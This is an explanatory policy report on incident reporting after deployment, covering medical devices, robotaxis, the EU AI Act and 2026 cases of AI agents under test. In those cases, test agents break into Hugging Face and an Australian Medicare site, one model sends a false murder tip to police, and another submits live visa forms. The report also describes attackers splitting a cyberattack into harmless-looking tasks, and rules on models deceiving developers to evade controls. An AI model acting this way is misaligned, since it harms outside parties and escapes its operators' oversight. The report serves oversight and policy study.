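The FDA's compromise is the predetermined change control plan, which Congress wrote into law in December 2022. In its application to sell a device, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their possible benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the agreed method.

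Suppose a company sells software that looks for strokes on brain scans. Its plan lets it release a version retrained on images from new scanners if that version finds at least 92% of strokes in a separate set of scans and raises no more false alarms than the old one. Hospitals report that the software is missing strokes on images from one new scanner. The company collects more of those images and retrains the software. The new version finds 94% of strokes in the test with no more false alarms, so the company can release it at once. If the new version had found only 90%, the company would have had to keep working on it or ask the FDA.

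Now suppose the hospitals report that doctors have started using the software on children, for whom it works badly. The manufacturer tested it only on adults, and the plan probably doesn't cover a new group of patients. The company can warn hospitals at once not to use the software on children, but retraining it for them would need a new review. Requiring a review is sensible, but it shows the limit of planning changes in advance. A company can plan for familiar problems such as drift and new equipment, but the most valuable reports often describe something nobody expected.

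A similar plan for driverless cars could require every update that affects prediction to pass a fixed set of test scenes with stopped school buses. These tests might have caught the August fault before release if one scene had included a bus that stayed stopped long enough for the software to treat it as an obstruction. They wouldn't have caught the remote assistant's wrong answer unless they had also covered remote assistants.

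### Drone makers in Ukraine

Ukrainian drone units and manufacturers work with much less outside review. A unit whose drones lose their radio link can message the manufacturer's engineers directly, sometimes with video from the flight. The engineers may change a frequency, an antenna or the software and send the unit a new version within days or weeks. Many makers are small companies, and some have repair workshops close to the front. The defence ministry approves models for state purchase through a simplified procedure, but nobody independently examines each change as the FDA might examine a change to a medical device.

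Units also influence designs by choosing what to buy. Under a government scheme, they earn points for strikes confirmed on video and can exchange the points for equipment in an online market. A manufacturer whose drones stop working loses orders quickly.

The main reason for this speed is that Russian forces keep changing their jamming. A radio that works this month may be useless a few months later, so a slow review could approve a fix for a problem that has already changed. Soldiers can also die because of a delay. The people who report a fault also try the fix, so the manufacturer soon hears if it didn't work.

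Frequent failures also make a fix easier to check. Suppose half of a unit's drones lose their link, and after a change only four of the next 20 do. If the change had made no difference, a result that good would happen less than 1% of the time. A busy unit could collect that evidence in a day or two, whereas Austin needed weeks of school traffic to learn much less. Quick changes therefore work best for frequent faults. If a fault is rare, such as misidentifying a vehicle once in 2,000 flights, the manufacturer may replace the software several times before anyone has enough flights to judge one version.

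The fast loop also loses information. Crews often can't recover a lost drone or its log, so they may not know whether jamming, a broken part or their own mistake brought it down. Several versions may be in use at once, and each unit's results depend on its skill and on the jamming it faces. If the jamming stops on the day a fix arrives, the fix will look better than it is. When feedback stays in private messages between a unit and its supplier, other manufacturers may have to discover the same fault themselves, as TWA's pilots had to in 1974.

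The bigger problem is that the feedback loop includes only people who want the drone to reach its target. Some drones can now steer themselves over the last stretch after the radio link fails. An update that makes this steering more reliable might also make it harder for the pilot to abort, and a unit that asked for more hits might not check for that. A civilian near the target can't message the manufacturer, and video that confirms a strike may not show who else was hurt. An independent reviewer could test the abort function on a few versions and collect reports of unintended harm without approving every new antenna.

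## How regulators learn: driverless cars and the EU AI Act

NHTSA learns about most faults in driverless cars only after the cars are on the road. Its most regular source is its crash-reporting order, which it first issued in 2021.

### The federal crash-reporting order

The order applies only to the companies it names, of which there were 106 in May 2026. They include carmakers, software developers and robotaxi operators. A company must report a crash on a public road if the automation was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it and the crash fits one of the rows below, which follow NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025):

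| Outcome | Automated driving | Driver assistance | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | Report | Report | Five days |
| Any vehicle towed away | Report | No report | Five days |
| Damage of more than $1,000 | Report | No report | 15th of the next month |
| Less damage, if the car hit something or no other vehicle was involved | Report | No report | 15th of the next month |

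The deadline runs from when the company first hears of the crash, even if it hasn't checked the facts, so the company can't gain time by investigating slowly, as an aircraft manufacturer can. A late, incomplete or false report can cost up to $27,874 a day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

NHTSA publishes most of each report, but a company can ask it to withhold the three fields an outside engineer would most want: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of what happened. NHTSA also removes the day of the crash and part of the vehicle's identification number, so a firefighter who remembers a crash would have trouble finding the company's report on it.

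The order survived, although in late 2024 Donald Trump's transition team recommended repealing it because it required "excessive" data collection, according to a Reuters report that Engadget's *Trump's team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes* summarises. Tesla, which reportedly hated the requirement, had reported 40 of the 45 fatal crashes in the data. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, pointed out that Tesla also had more cars with driver assistance on the road and collected more crash data than its rivals. The counts therefore need careful interpretation, but that doesn't justify ending their collection.

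In April 2025 NHTSA kept the order but reduced its requirements. Companies now have five days to report the worst crashes, some of which they previously had to report within one day. They no longer have to report a crash involving driver assistance if it was reportable only because a vehicle was towed, or file a report for a month without crashes. The last change saves little work, and it means that NHTSA, unlike California, can't tell a month without crashes from a missing report. Consumer Reports was glad the order had survived but objected that the new version did little about underreporting.

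Several commenters asked NHTSA in spring 2026 to collect more information. NHTSA replied in May that reports of near misses would increase the burden on companies. It estimates that reporting now takes about 110 companies a total of 19,208 hours a year, which is only about ten full-time jobs. But the objection has some merit, because a full report takes about two hours. NHTSA expects roughly 5,425 reportable crashes a year involving automated driving, and if companies also had to report ten near misses for each crash, the extra work would exceed 100,000 hours. A monthly count of a few kinds of near miss, such as blocked emergency vehicles, would take far less time. NHTSA didn't discuss that option in its reply.

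The order as written runs until April 2028. According to a legal update on Mondaq, NHTSA wants to replace it with a permanent regulation and planned to propose one in November 2025. In a May 2026 notice, NHTSA said it was still planning to propose the regulation and asked the White House budget office to reinstate its approval for collecting the reports.

### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet.

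Cruise's staff knew about the dragging by the next morning. They met officials that day and played a video of the crash, but didn't mention the dragging aloud. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate later found that a poor internet connection may have kept some officials from seeing the whole video. The firm didn't find that staff had set out to deceive officials, but it blamed bad leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

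California's DMV said it learned of the dragging from another agency. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The financial penalties came later:

- $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services
- $1.5 million to NHTSA for incomplete crash reports
- $500,000 in an agreement with federal prosecutors, in which Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence an investigation

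The fines add up to about $2.1 million. General Motors, which owned Cruise, had spent more than $10 billion on the company before it stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024. General Motors blamed cost and competition for that decision, but Cruise had also lost permission to operate in its main market. For a company of that size, the risk of losing a permit is a far stronger reason to be honest than the fines.

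The omission was easy to make because the crash form mostly covers events up to the impact. What the car did afterwards belongs in the written account, one of the fields that a company can ask to keep secret. NHTSA could compare Cruise's account with the video only after it had the whole video and somebody had watched it to the end.

In 2026 some commenters asked NHTSA to require independent checks of companies' reports. NHTSA declined, arguing that checks would delay the reports and that it investigates when it needs to. A check before the first report would delay it, but NHTSA could keep the five-day deadline and require companies to send, a week or two later, the complete recording of any crash that injures a pedestrian. NHTSA could then notice omissions even in reports it had no reason to suspect.

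### San Francisco's firefighters

In April 2022 a San Francisco fire engine heading to a fire moved into the oncoming lane to pass a double-parked garbage truck, and met an empty Cruise car coming the other way. The car stopped but didn't back up, so the garbage truck's driver had to move his truck. Cruise estimated the delay at about 25 seconds.

Fire crews started to record their encounters with robotaxis on the fire department's own forms. In January 2023 firefighters smashed the window of a Cruise car to keep it from driving over their hoses. By August the department had counted 55 robotaxi incidents that year. It collected these reports voluntarily, because its crews kept complaining and because the companies' public figures covered crashes but not obstruction.

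Cruise and Waymo both trained firefighters to deal with their cars and gave them phone numbers to call. Cruise also said that its cars had encountered emergency vehicles more than 168,000 times in San Francisco in the first seven months of 2023. Even if all 55 incidents had involved Cruise, that would be only one for about every 3,000 encounters. Encounters are the right kind of denominator, but Cruise decided what counted as one, and an ambulance passing on the other side of the road is much easier to deal with than a street full of hoses. Nobody had the equivalent figure for human drivers, which the comparison also needs because they sometimes block fire engines too.

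The city had no power to stop the cars, because in California the DMV licenses the vehicles and the utilities commission licenses the passenger service. On 10 August 2023, after hearing from the fire department, the commission voted 3–1 to let both companies sell rides throughout the city at any hour. One commissioner who voted in favour acknowledged that the commission didn't yet have the data to compare the cars with human drivers. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine on an emergency call, injuring the car's passenger. The DMV began investigating and asked Cruise to halve its fleet in the meantime.

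Cruise's fleet left the streets after the October crash, while Waymo's kept growing and reached other cities. In late May 2026 a Waymo car in Dallas partly blocked the route of fire trucks heading to a burning apartment building, according to local reports cited in Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). By June, Texas had tightened its rules, and companies will need a licence and a plan for dealing with emergency crews, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

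On 8 July 2026 the head of NHTSA, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the developers of driverless systems that the agency had found a "clear pattern" of cars interfering with police and other emergency crews. Some had driven into active emergency scenes. Others had blocked ambulances and firefighters, or had failed to respond to flares, smoke or traffic cones. Morrison denied that these were rare "edge cases" and called the inability to handle them a "functional insufficiency". Safety engineers use this term when a system can't do something it needs to do, even though nothing in it is broken. The term describes the Cruise car of April 2022 well, since that car did stop for the fire engine.

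### Why it took four years

Most of these events weren't crashes, so the federal order didn't require companies to report them. Of the San Francisco incidents above, only the collision with the fire engine clearly met the definition.

NHTSA could still have known about the problem, and to some extent it did. It takes complaints about automated vehicles from anyone, through its website and a hotline. In September 2022, San Francisco's transport officials described cars blocking traffic and a fire engine in their comments on a General Motors request to NHTSA. That December, NHTSA opened an investigation into Cruise, partly about cars that stopped in traffic and stayed there. Yet in July 2026, NHTSA said it had identified the pattern "over the past several months".

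The delay is defensible. In 2022 and 2023 most of the evidence came from San Francisco, and much of it was about Cruise, which then shut down its service. An official could reasonably have expected the problem to shrink after that. It took reports about Waymo's cars from several cities to show that the problem wasn't limited to Cruise or to San Francisco's streets.

But NHTSA had no figures to test that expectation, which weakens the defence. Suppose that from 2023 every company had reported each month how many emergency vehicles its cars had met and how many they had blocked. If the share blocked by Waymo's cars had been falling quickly, NHTSA might not have needed to write to the whole industry. If the share had stayed flat while the fleet doubled, NHTSA would have known that the number of blocked crews was doubling too, and could have written its letter a year or two earlier.

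Deciding what counted as a safety problem also took time. NHTSA's strongest power is to make companies fix defects that pose an unreasonable risk, and it mostly finds defects by looking at crashes. A 25-second stop is hard to fit into that work because the car hurt nobody, and the person the delay might have hurt was in a burning building several streets away.

### What followed the letter

Morrison promised meetings with developers by the end of July. The letter was only a request to hear companies' solutions, though some coverage, including Popa's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* (2026), treated the date as a deadline for fixing the problem. The letter named no company and set no standard that a car could pass or fail, as the law firm Holland & Knight points out on Mondaq (2026). In an interview for Stillman's *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous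 vehicle behavior*, Morrison described the practical problem, which is that fire crews don't bring extra people to drive away cars.

Kevin Mullin, a Democratic congressman from California, then introduced a bill with the deadlines that the letter lacked. Companies would have to answer an emergency hotline within 30 seconds. Emergency services could order cars to keep out of an area for up to 72 hours, and the cars would have two minutes to comply. NHTSA would have two years to set minimum standards for how the cars behave around emergency crews. Companies that broke the rules would face fines. California already has similar rules for hotlines and closed areas. The provisions that Holland & Knight describes would help crews deal with a car at the scene, but they don't include a way for crews to report afterwards that a car ignored an order. NHTSA would need those reports to write good standards.

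At the end of July NHTSA said it would update its technical guidance on automated vehicles for the first time since 2017, with emergency crews as one of the subjects. It invited comments, and NACTO's *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026) is the response of a group of city transport agencies. NHTSA is also working on tests of driving competence. In October it proposed standards for optional turquoise lamps that show when a vehicle has an automated driving system. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) explains that the lamps could help emergency crews recognise these vehicles, though crews would still have to get them out of the way.

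NHTSA scheduled a workshop for 1 and 2 December to discuss, among other things, progress on the guidance. Z100 Portland's *Firefighter Concerns Over Waymo* (2026) reports that on 2 December firefighters in Portland, Oregon, were asking their city council to deal with their concerns before Waymo's cars arrived. Five months after the letter, the federal government had proposed several measures that might help but had not yet made a binding rule.

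### Making permission depend on experience

A regulator that learns about a problem late can limit the damage if a company's permission to operate was narrow to begin with, and grows only as the record improves. Governments have tried several versions of this idea:

| Scheme | What the record can change | Who decides | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AV STEP (US) | Exemptions from vehicle standards | NHTSA | Withdrawn in June 2026 |
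| Zoox's exemption (US) | The conditions under which Zoox operates | NHTSA | Granted in July 2026 |
| California's permits | Where, when and how many cars run | DMV | In use |
| Automated Vehicles Act (Britain) | Authorisation of a type of vehicle | Transport secretary | Passed in 2024; full start planned for late 2027 |
| UN regulation on automated driving | Approval of a type of vehicle | National authorities | Working party approved the text in January 2026; final vote due that June |

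NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a voluntary programme, in January 2025. Companies that joined would have reported on their operations, let NHTSA publish some of the information and had independent assessors examine their safety work. In return, they could have received exemptions from vehicle standards written for human drivers. NHTSA withdrew the proposal on 26 June 2026 because it expected few companies to join. According to the law firm Crowell, on Mondaq (2026), a carmakers' group thought the burden of reporting would outweigh the benefits for most applicants, while the National Safety Council, a safety charity, wanted the programme to be compulsory.

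Both objections point to the same weakness in AV STEP. NHTSA would have learned most from Waymo, which runs the largest US fleet, but Waymo had less reason to join than other companies. Its cars have steering wheels and brake pedals, so they already operate without an exemption, and the program had little to offer the company in exchange for more reporting.

Zoox, which Amazon owns, did need an exemption, because its robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals. On 30 July 2026 NHTSA exempted it from parts of eight standards and allowed it to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. Hunton (2026), another law firm, highlights an unusual condition that lets NHTSA issue "Operational Authorizations" and update or expand them as the technology matures. NHTSA might, for example, first allow Zoox on city streets in good weather, then add motorways after a year without serious trouble. Zoox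 still needs permission from each state that requires it.

The exemption gives NHTSA more leverage than AV STEP does, because Zoox can't sell rides in its own vehicle without it. Oddly, though, NHTSA has a continuing say over Zoox, which may deploy at most 5,000 cars under the exemption, but not over Waymo, which had more than 3,000 on the road by the end of 2025. To intervene with Waymo, it has to open an investigation and look for a defect.

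California can act sooner. On 11 November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, six days after three of them drove into a construction zone and five days after another tried to get past police cars that were slowing traffic. The DMV also cited similar incidents in May. Waymo said that nobody was hurt in the construction zones and that the cars hit nothing. By July it had suspended freeway rides and recalled thousands of cars over the same kind of fault, and it had since resumed the rides. Kelety's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that the restriction will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has taken effective corrective action. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* (2026) reports that Waymo also stopped freeway rides in other states and filed two recalls within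 days.

The DMV restricted Waymo because of near misses, in less than a week, and left its city service running. The restriction also put the burden of proof on Waymo, whereas NHTSA generally has to show that a defect exists. The DMV now has the hard task of deciding what would count as proof. If cars entered construction zones only once every few months, several trouble-free months with test drivers would be weak evidence that the fix had worked. Test runs through many staged construction zones would be stronger evidence.

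Since July, police in the state have been able to issue notices of noncompliance, which aren't fines. The notices should give the DMV more of this kind of evidence, but their value depends on whether the DMV groups them by fault and compares the counts with mileage.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to monitor whether authorised self-driving vehicles drive at least as well as a careful and competent human driver, and to publish its findings every year. A company must get an authorisation before its vehicle can drive itself, and it remains responsible for how the vehicle drives. The government can demand information from the company, fine it, or change, suspend or withdraw the authorisation.

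The Act also creates inspectors who investigate incidents to find out what happened and reduce future risk. Establishing blame or liability is legally outside their role. They resemble the US National Transportation Safety Board, but they will specialise in automated vehicles. Engineers should find it easier to be frank with them than with an official who can fine their employer. But withholding safety information from the authorities, or giving them false information, is a crime that can lead to prison, and the maximum sentence is higher if someone dies or is seriously hurt as a result. If a similar law had applied to Cruise, its managers would have had a personal reason to disclose the dragging.

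None of this has been tested. The government still has to write much of the detail in secondary rules. It plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. Until then, companies can run pilot services under a separate permit scheme.

The planned UN regulation is meant for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, as in Europe and Japan. A manufacturer would have to present a safety case, then monitor its vehicles in use and report what it found. The EU has had comparable duties for fully automated vehicles since 2022. Manufacturers there have to report more than crashes, including, for example, a vehicle that drove outside the conditions it was designed for or failed to reach a safe stop when it needed to. The US order doesn't cover these near misses. A car that stops correctly but in front of an ambulance might still go unreported in the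 EU, because the manufacturer's software may not detect a problem.

### The AI Act after a system is on sale

Driverless cars fall almost entirely outside the EU AI Act because the EU regulates them through its vehicle laws. The Act's reporting duties cover other "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as choosing job applicants, triaging emergency patients or managing a power grid, or because it is a safety part of a regulated product, such as a lift. The Act calls the designer the "provider" and the operator the "deployer".

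Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the designer to keep collecting and analysing data on how its system performs for as long as the system is in use, and to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Some of the data comes from operators. The designer must write a monitoring plan and, where relevant, analyse how its system interacts with other AI systems. It must actively collect data rather than wait for complaints, which makes the article stronger on paper than the US rules for medical devices.

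Article 73 requires the designer to report a "serious incident" to the authority in the country where it happened. An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly led to one of four outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

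The designer must report an incident as soon as it has established that the system caused it, or that this is reasonably likely. The report is due no later than 15 days after the designer or, where applicable, the operator became aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone died and two days for a serious disruption of a power grid. Suppose a hospital learns on 1 March that its triage software may have left a patient waiting too long, with serious harm to her health. The hospital must tell the designer immediately, and the designer must report by 16 March. The designer can send an incomplete report first and add to it later.

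The designer then has to investigate and correct the problem. It must tell the authority before changing the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. This rule is valuable for software because a quick update could otherwise destroy the evidence. The authority has seven days from the report to take appropriate measures.

Operators must watch how the system performs, tell the designer what they find, and keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. The clerk who discovers a false payment at the end of the quarter would probably still find the log if her company's agent counted as high-risk.

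These duties were due to start in August 2026. A new EU law postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The technical standards that companies need were late, and the delay gives companies more time to prepare. But hospitals and employers are already using such systems, so the authorities will miss more than a year of experience with their use.

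If a nurse notices the triage error in time, it is only a near miss and Article 73 doesn't apply. The event belongs in the designer's own monitoring, which the authority can ask to see but doesn't receive automatically. A near miss could, however, give an operator reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, and the operator must then stop using it and inform both the designer and the authority. A hospital that depends on the software has a motive not to reach that conclusion, because it would have to switch the software off. The US rule for medical devices is better here because it covers some near misses without requiring the hospital to give up the device.

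### When two systems cause one harm

The European Commission published draft guidelines on Article 73 in September 2025. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) argues that the draft assumes one system, one event and one cause. Its examples of incidents that don't fit include pricing programs at rival German petrol stations, which reacted to each other and raised prices without any agreement to do so. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading systems triggered each other's trades and wiped nearly a trillion dollars from share values within minutes.

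Suppose a hospital uses one company's software to score how urgently patients need treatment and another's to put them in a queue. The first company releases an update that gives more patients similar scores. The second company's software treats close scores as ties and puts whoever arrived first at the front. A patient with a failing heart waits three hours and suffers lasting damage. Each company checks its own logs and finds that its software worked as specified. Each could honestly conclude that its system probably wasn't the cause, and then neither would report the incident.

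The Act covers harm even if a system leads to it only "indirectly", and Article 72 already requires designers to look at interactions. The Commission could therefore settle much of this by stating in its guidelines that each designer should report when its system was one of several likely causes. The guidelines wouldn't bind the courts, but most companies would follow them.

The EU would have to change the Act, not just improve the guidelines, to bring some of the other examples under Article 73. Software that sets petrol prices or trades shares isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 73 wouldn't apply to it even if only one system were involved. Higher petrol prices don't fit any of the four serious outcomes either. Fernández Ashman and colleagues also mention attackers who used Anthropic's Claude for a cyberattack by splitting the attack into harmless-looking tasks, but Claude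 is a general-purpose model, and the Act has separate duties for the makers of the most capable such models.

They also object that the draft gives users, researchers and campaign groups no structured way to report an incident. The Act lets anyone complain to an authority, but only about a breach of the Act. The heart patient's family could describe three hours in a waiting room, but they would probably not know that two programs had decided her place in the queue, let alone which company had broken which article.

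## How reporting works for AI agents

An AI agent can affect people who have never used it, on websites that its designer doesn't run. Several of the best-known cases of 2026 happened while AI companies were training or testing their own models, so the designer was also the operator. The people affected were outside those companies, and some couldn't have known that an AI agent was involved.

### Who noticed, and how long notice took

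In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion before OpenAI traced it to its own models, according to an OpenAI post quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to 11–13 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible and said so publicly the next day.

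OpenAI also had to apologise to Australia for unauthorised access to a website of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. ASPI (2026), an Australian research institute, places the breach some weeks after 27 May and reports that OpenAI apologised for the late notice too. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* puts the delay at 84 days. OpenAI had apologised by 2 October, so the breach must have happened by 10 July.

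The other two cases involved Anthropic's Claude models. On 18 July, one model sent a made-up tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website while generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The tip went to spam and never reached investigators. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes another model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form but submitted 20 incomplete applications on the State Department's live website. The department processed none of them.

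| Case | Event | Detection | Notice to those affected | Time from event to notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI identified its own agents on 20 July | By 21 July | 10 days at most |
| Medicare website | Between June and 10 July | OpenAI, at some point in the next 84 days | By 2 October | 84 days |
| Philadelphia police | 18 July | Anthropic, 28 September | 7 October | 81 days |
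| Visa forms | One in May, 19 in August | Anthropic, late September | By 9 October | About four months or more for the first |

The fastest notice came in the one case where the victim clearly detected the problem first. Hugging Face knew someone was inside its systems, but not who. The police had much less evidence, because a false tip in a spam folder looks like any other spam. The spam filter prevented the harm, but it also meant nobody had a reason to report the tip.

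In Philadelphia, Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and nine more to tell the police, who called the delay "unacceptable". Searching old records is slow and can miss incidents. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found three break-ins by its own models, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It had scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests, but SecurityWeek reports that the scan missed a separate batch. Anthropic came across that batch in August while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator, and found a fourth break-in from January.

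Late notice also makes an incident harder to investigate. In the TechRadar article, an executive at the security company Mitiga writes that organisations typically keep logs for 90 days. If they had done so, the Philadelphia police would have had nine days to save their records after hearing from Anthropic, and the Australians six. The State Department's log of the May application would already have been deleted. Google took even longer, about four months, to confirm that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May.

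### What the laws required

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the developers of the largest AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. There are four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and a death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
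- the developer loses control of a model, and a death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The Hugging Face breach caused no harm on that scale, and California officials said it fell below the reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI. Only the last category could have covered a breach without injury or enormous damage. OpenAI would have had to report the breach under that category if the agents had deceived the company in a way that showed a catastrophe had become materially more likely. The false tip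 and the visa forms fall even further below the threshold.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition but takes effect only on 1 January 2027, so it applied to none of the four cases.

The EU has separate rules for general-purpose AI models that pose "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations does. The makers of these models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets specific deadlines. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It then sends updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

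| | California | New York | EU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Threshold | Catastrophic harm, some injuries, or dangerous deception | The same | Serious harm or, under the code, a serious cyber breach |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | Two to 15 days under the code |
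| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new state office | AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

GovAI reports that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach. The code's five-day period would have run from 20 July, when OpenAI learned its models were involved, to 25 July. It is less clear whether the EU rules covered the Medicare breach, which was also a cyber breach but happened outside the EU. The false tip and the visa forms probably fell outside the EU rules, because neither did serious harm.

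All these deadlines start when the company discovers or establishes something, so they don't shorten the time before that, which is the longest part of the delay. If New York's 72-hour deadline had applied to the false tip, Anthropic would have had to report by 1 October instead of 7 October, cutting six days from a delay of 81. The report would also have gone to the state, because none of the three regimes requires the company to tell the victim. A police department in Philadelphia might then have learned about the tip only if an official in another state had passed the report on.

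### What the October practices ask for

On 16 October 2026 three US agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of advanced AI agents. NIST, which writes technical standards, developed them with the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. The document uses "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "AI" because President Trump had ordered officials to do so.

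The agencies define a "control incident" as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's rules, controls or security measures. These safeguards limit an agent's task or keep people in charge of the agent. A "control near-miss" is an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but didn't become one. National Law Review distinguishes control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, from conventional cybersecurity incidents, in which the computer system is the target.

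A control incident doesn't have to harm anyone, so every event ranks one step higher under the practices than in Wei and Heim's vocabulary. Wei and Heim would call a false tip that a spam filter stops a near miss, because it could have wasted detectives' time but didn't. Under the practices, it is probably a full control incident. A control near-miss would come earlier, for example if a network block stopped an agent from opening a live police website. The agencies are therefore inviting companies to share events that neither California nor the EU requires them to report.

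Deciding what counts as an incident still takes judgement. Anthropic had told Claude not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but it hadn't ruled out submitting forms, so Claude didn't clearly break an explicit rule. But the definition also covers implicit rules, and few operators would think they needed to forbid lying to the police about a murder. The visa forms fit the definition more easily, as Hoefer says, because the agent was working on a live government website instead of the practice version. It's also unclear whether the 20 applications count as one incident, two (one for May and one for August) or 20.

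"Uninstructed" excludes anything that an attacker told the agent to do, so the agencies would treat the payment agent that obeyed hidden text in a supplier's email as instructed. Its false payment would be a security problem but not a control incident. The distinction is useful to a researcher who wants to know why models depart from their instructions, but less so to the clerk, who sees only a wrong account number and would have to identify the cause before choosing the right kind of report.

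The practices ask companies to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including third parties it only passed through on the way to its target, and to give those parties' investigators a timeline and transcripts. After meeting any legal duties, a company can voluntarily report control incidents and near misses to NIST and the NSA. It should tell the public, where appropriate, "as early as feasible", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. A company that followed the practices would give the Philadelphia police much more than a warning that something had happened, but the practices set no fixed deadline.

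The agencies wrote the document mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but it may also apply to firms that use agents in their business. NIST also plans to examine reporting and information sharing more broadly, and may write separate guidance on the malfunction or misuse of AI systems. MeriTalk reports that this plan has no deadlines.

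### Obligatory in Washington, but without a penalty

A week before those voluntary practices came out, the White House described reporting as compulsory. On 4 October, Trump set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. After Anthropic disclosed the visa and police cases, the task force said that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair the harm. It called this a national security duty. The statement didn't specify how officials would check compliance or punish companies that didn't report incidents, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*.

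At its first formal meeting, in mid-October, the task force put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a reporting process. On 17 October, Clayton said that the task force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. This suggests that the earlier statement had not created a legal duty. In early November, Hoefer described the government as still building a reporting system. The task force has 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to send its recommendations to the president.

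Hoefer partly reconciles the two positions by pointing out that they cover different kinds of incident. The task force is concerned with breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get round a model's safeguards) as well as uninstructed actions, but the visa case falls under both positions. A company that found a similar case in December would have to reconcile a White House statement calling for immediate reports with federal guidance under which reporting to NIST and the NSA was voluntary. The sensible response is to report it. The company might still worry about how much to say, because the task force had promised not to tolerate late reports without defining "late". "Immediately" could mean within hours of the first suspicion, or as soon as the company has confirmed what happened.

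Australia's federal government wants AI companies to report incidents involving rogue agents both to the organisation affected and to the Australian Signals Directorate, its cyber intelligence agency. This would fill the gap in the Californian and EU rules, because the company would tell the victim directly. At the start of October the government hoped to introduce the legislation before the end of 2026, but it would not bind companies until Parliament passed it. OpenAI has promised an Australian task force to recommend improvements to incident reporting.

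A duty to tell the victim would have helped most in the Medicare case, if OpenAI knew of the breach well before it gave notice, as its apology for the delay suggests. It would have helped less in Philadelphia, where Anthropic took nine days to tell the police after finding the tip. Also requiring companies to check agents' outside activity regularly, perhaps once a week during a test, would deal with the other 72.

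### What companies disclose by choice

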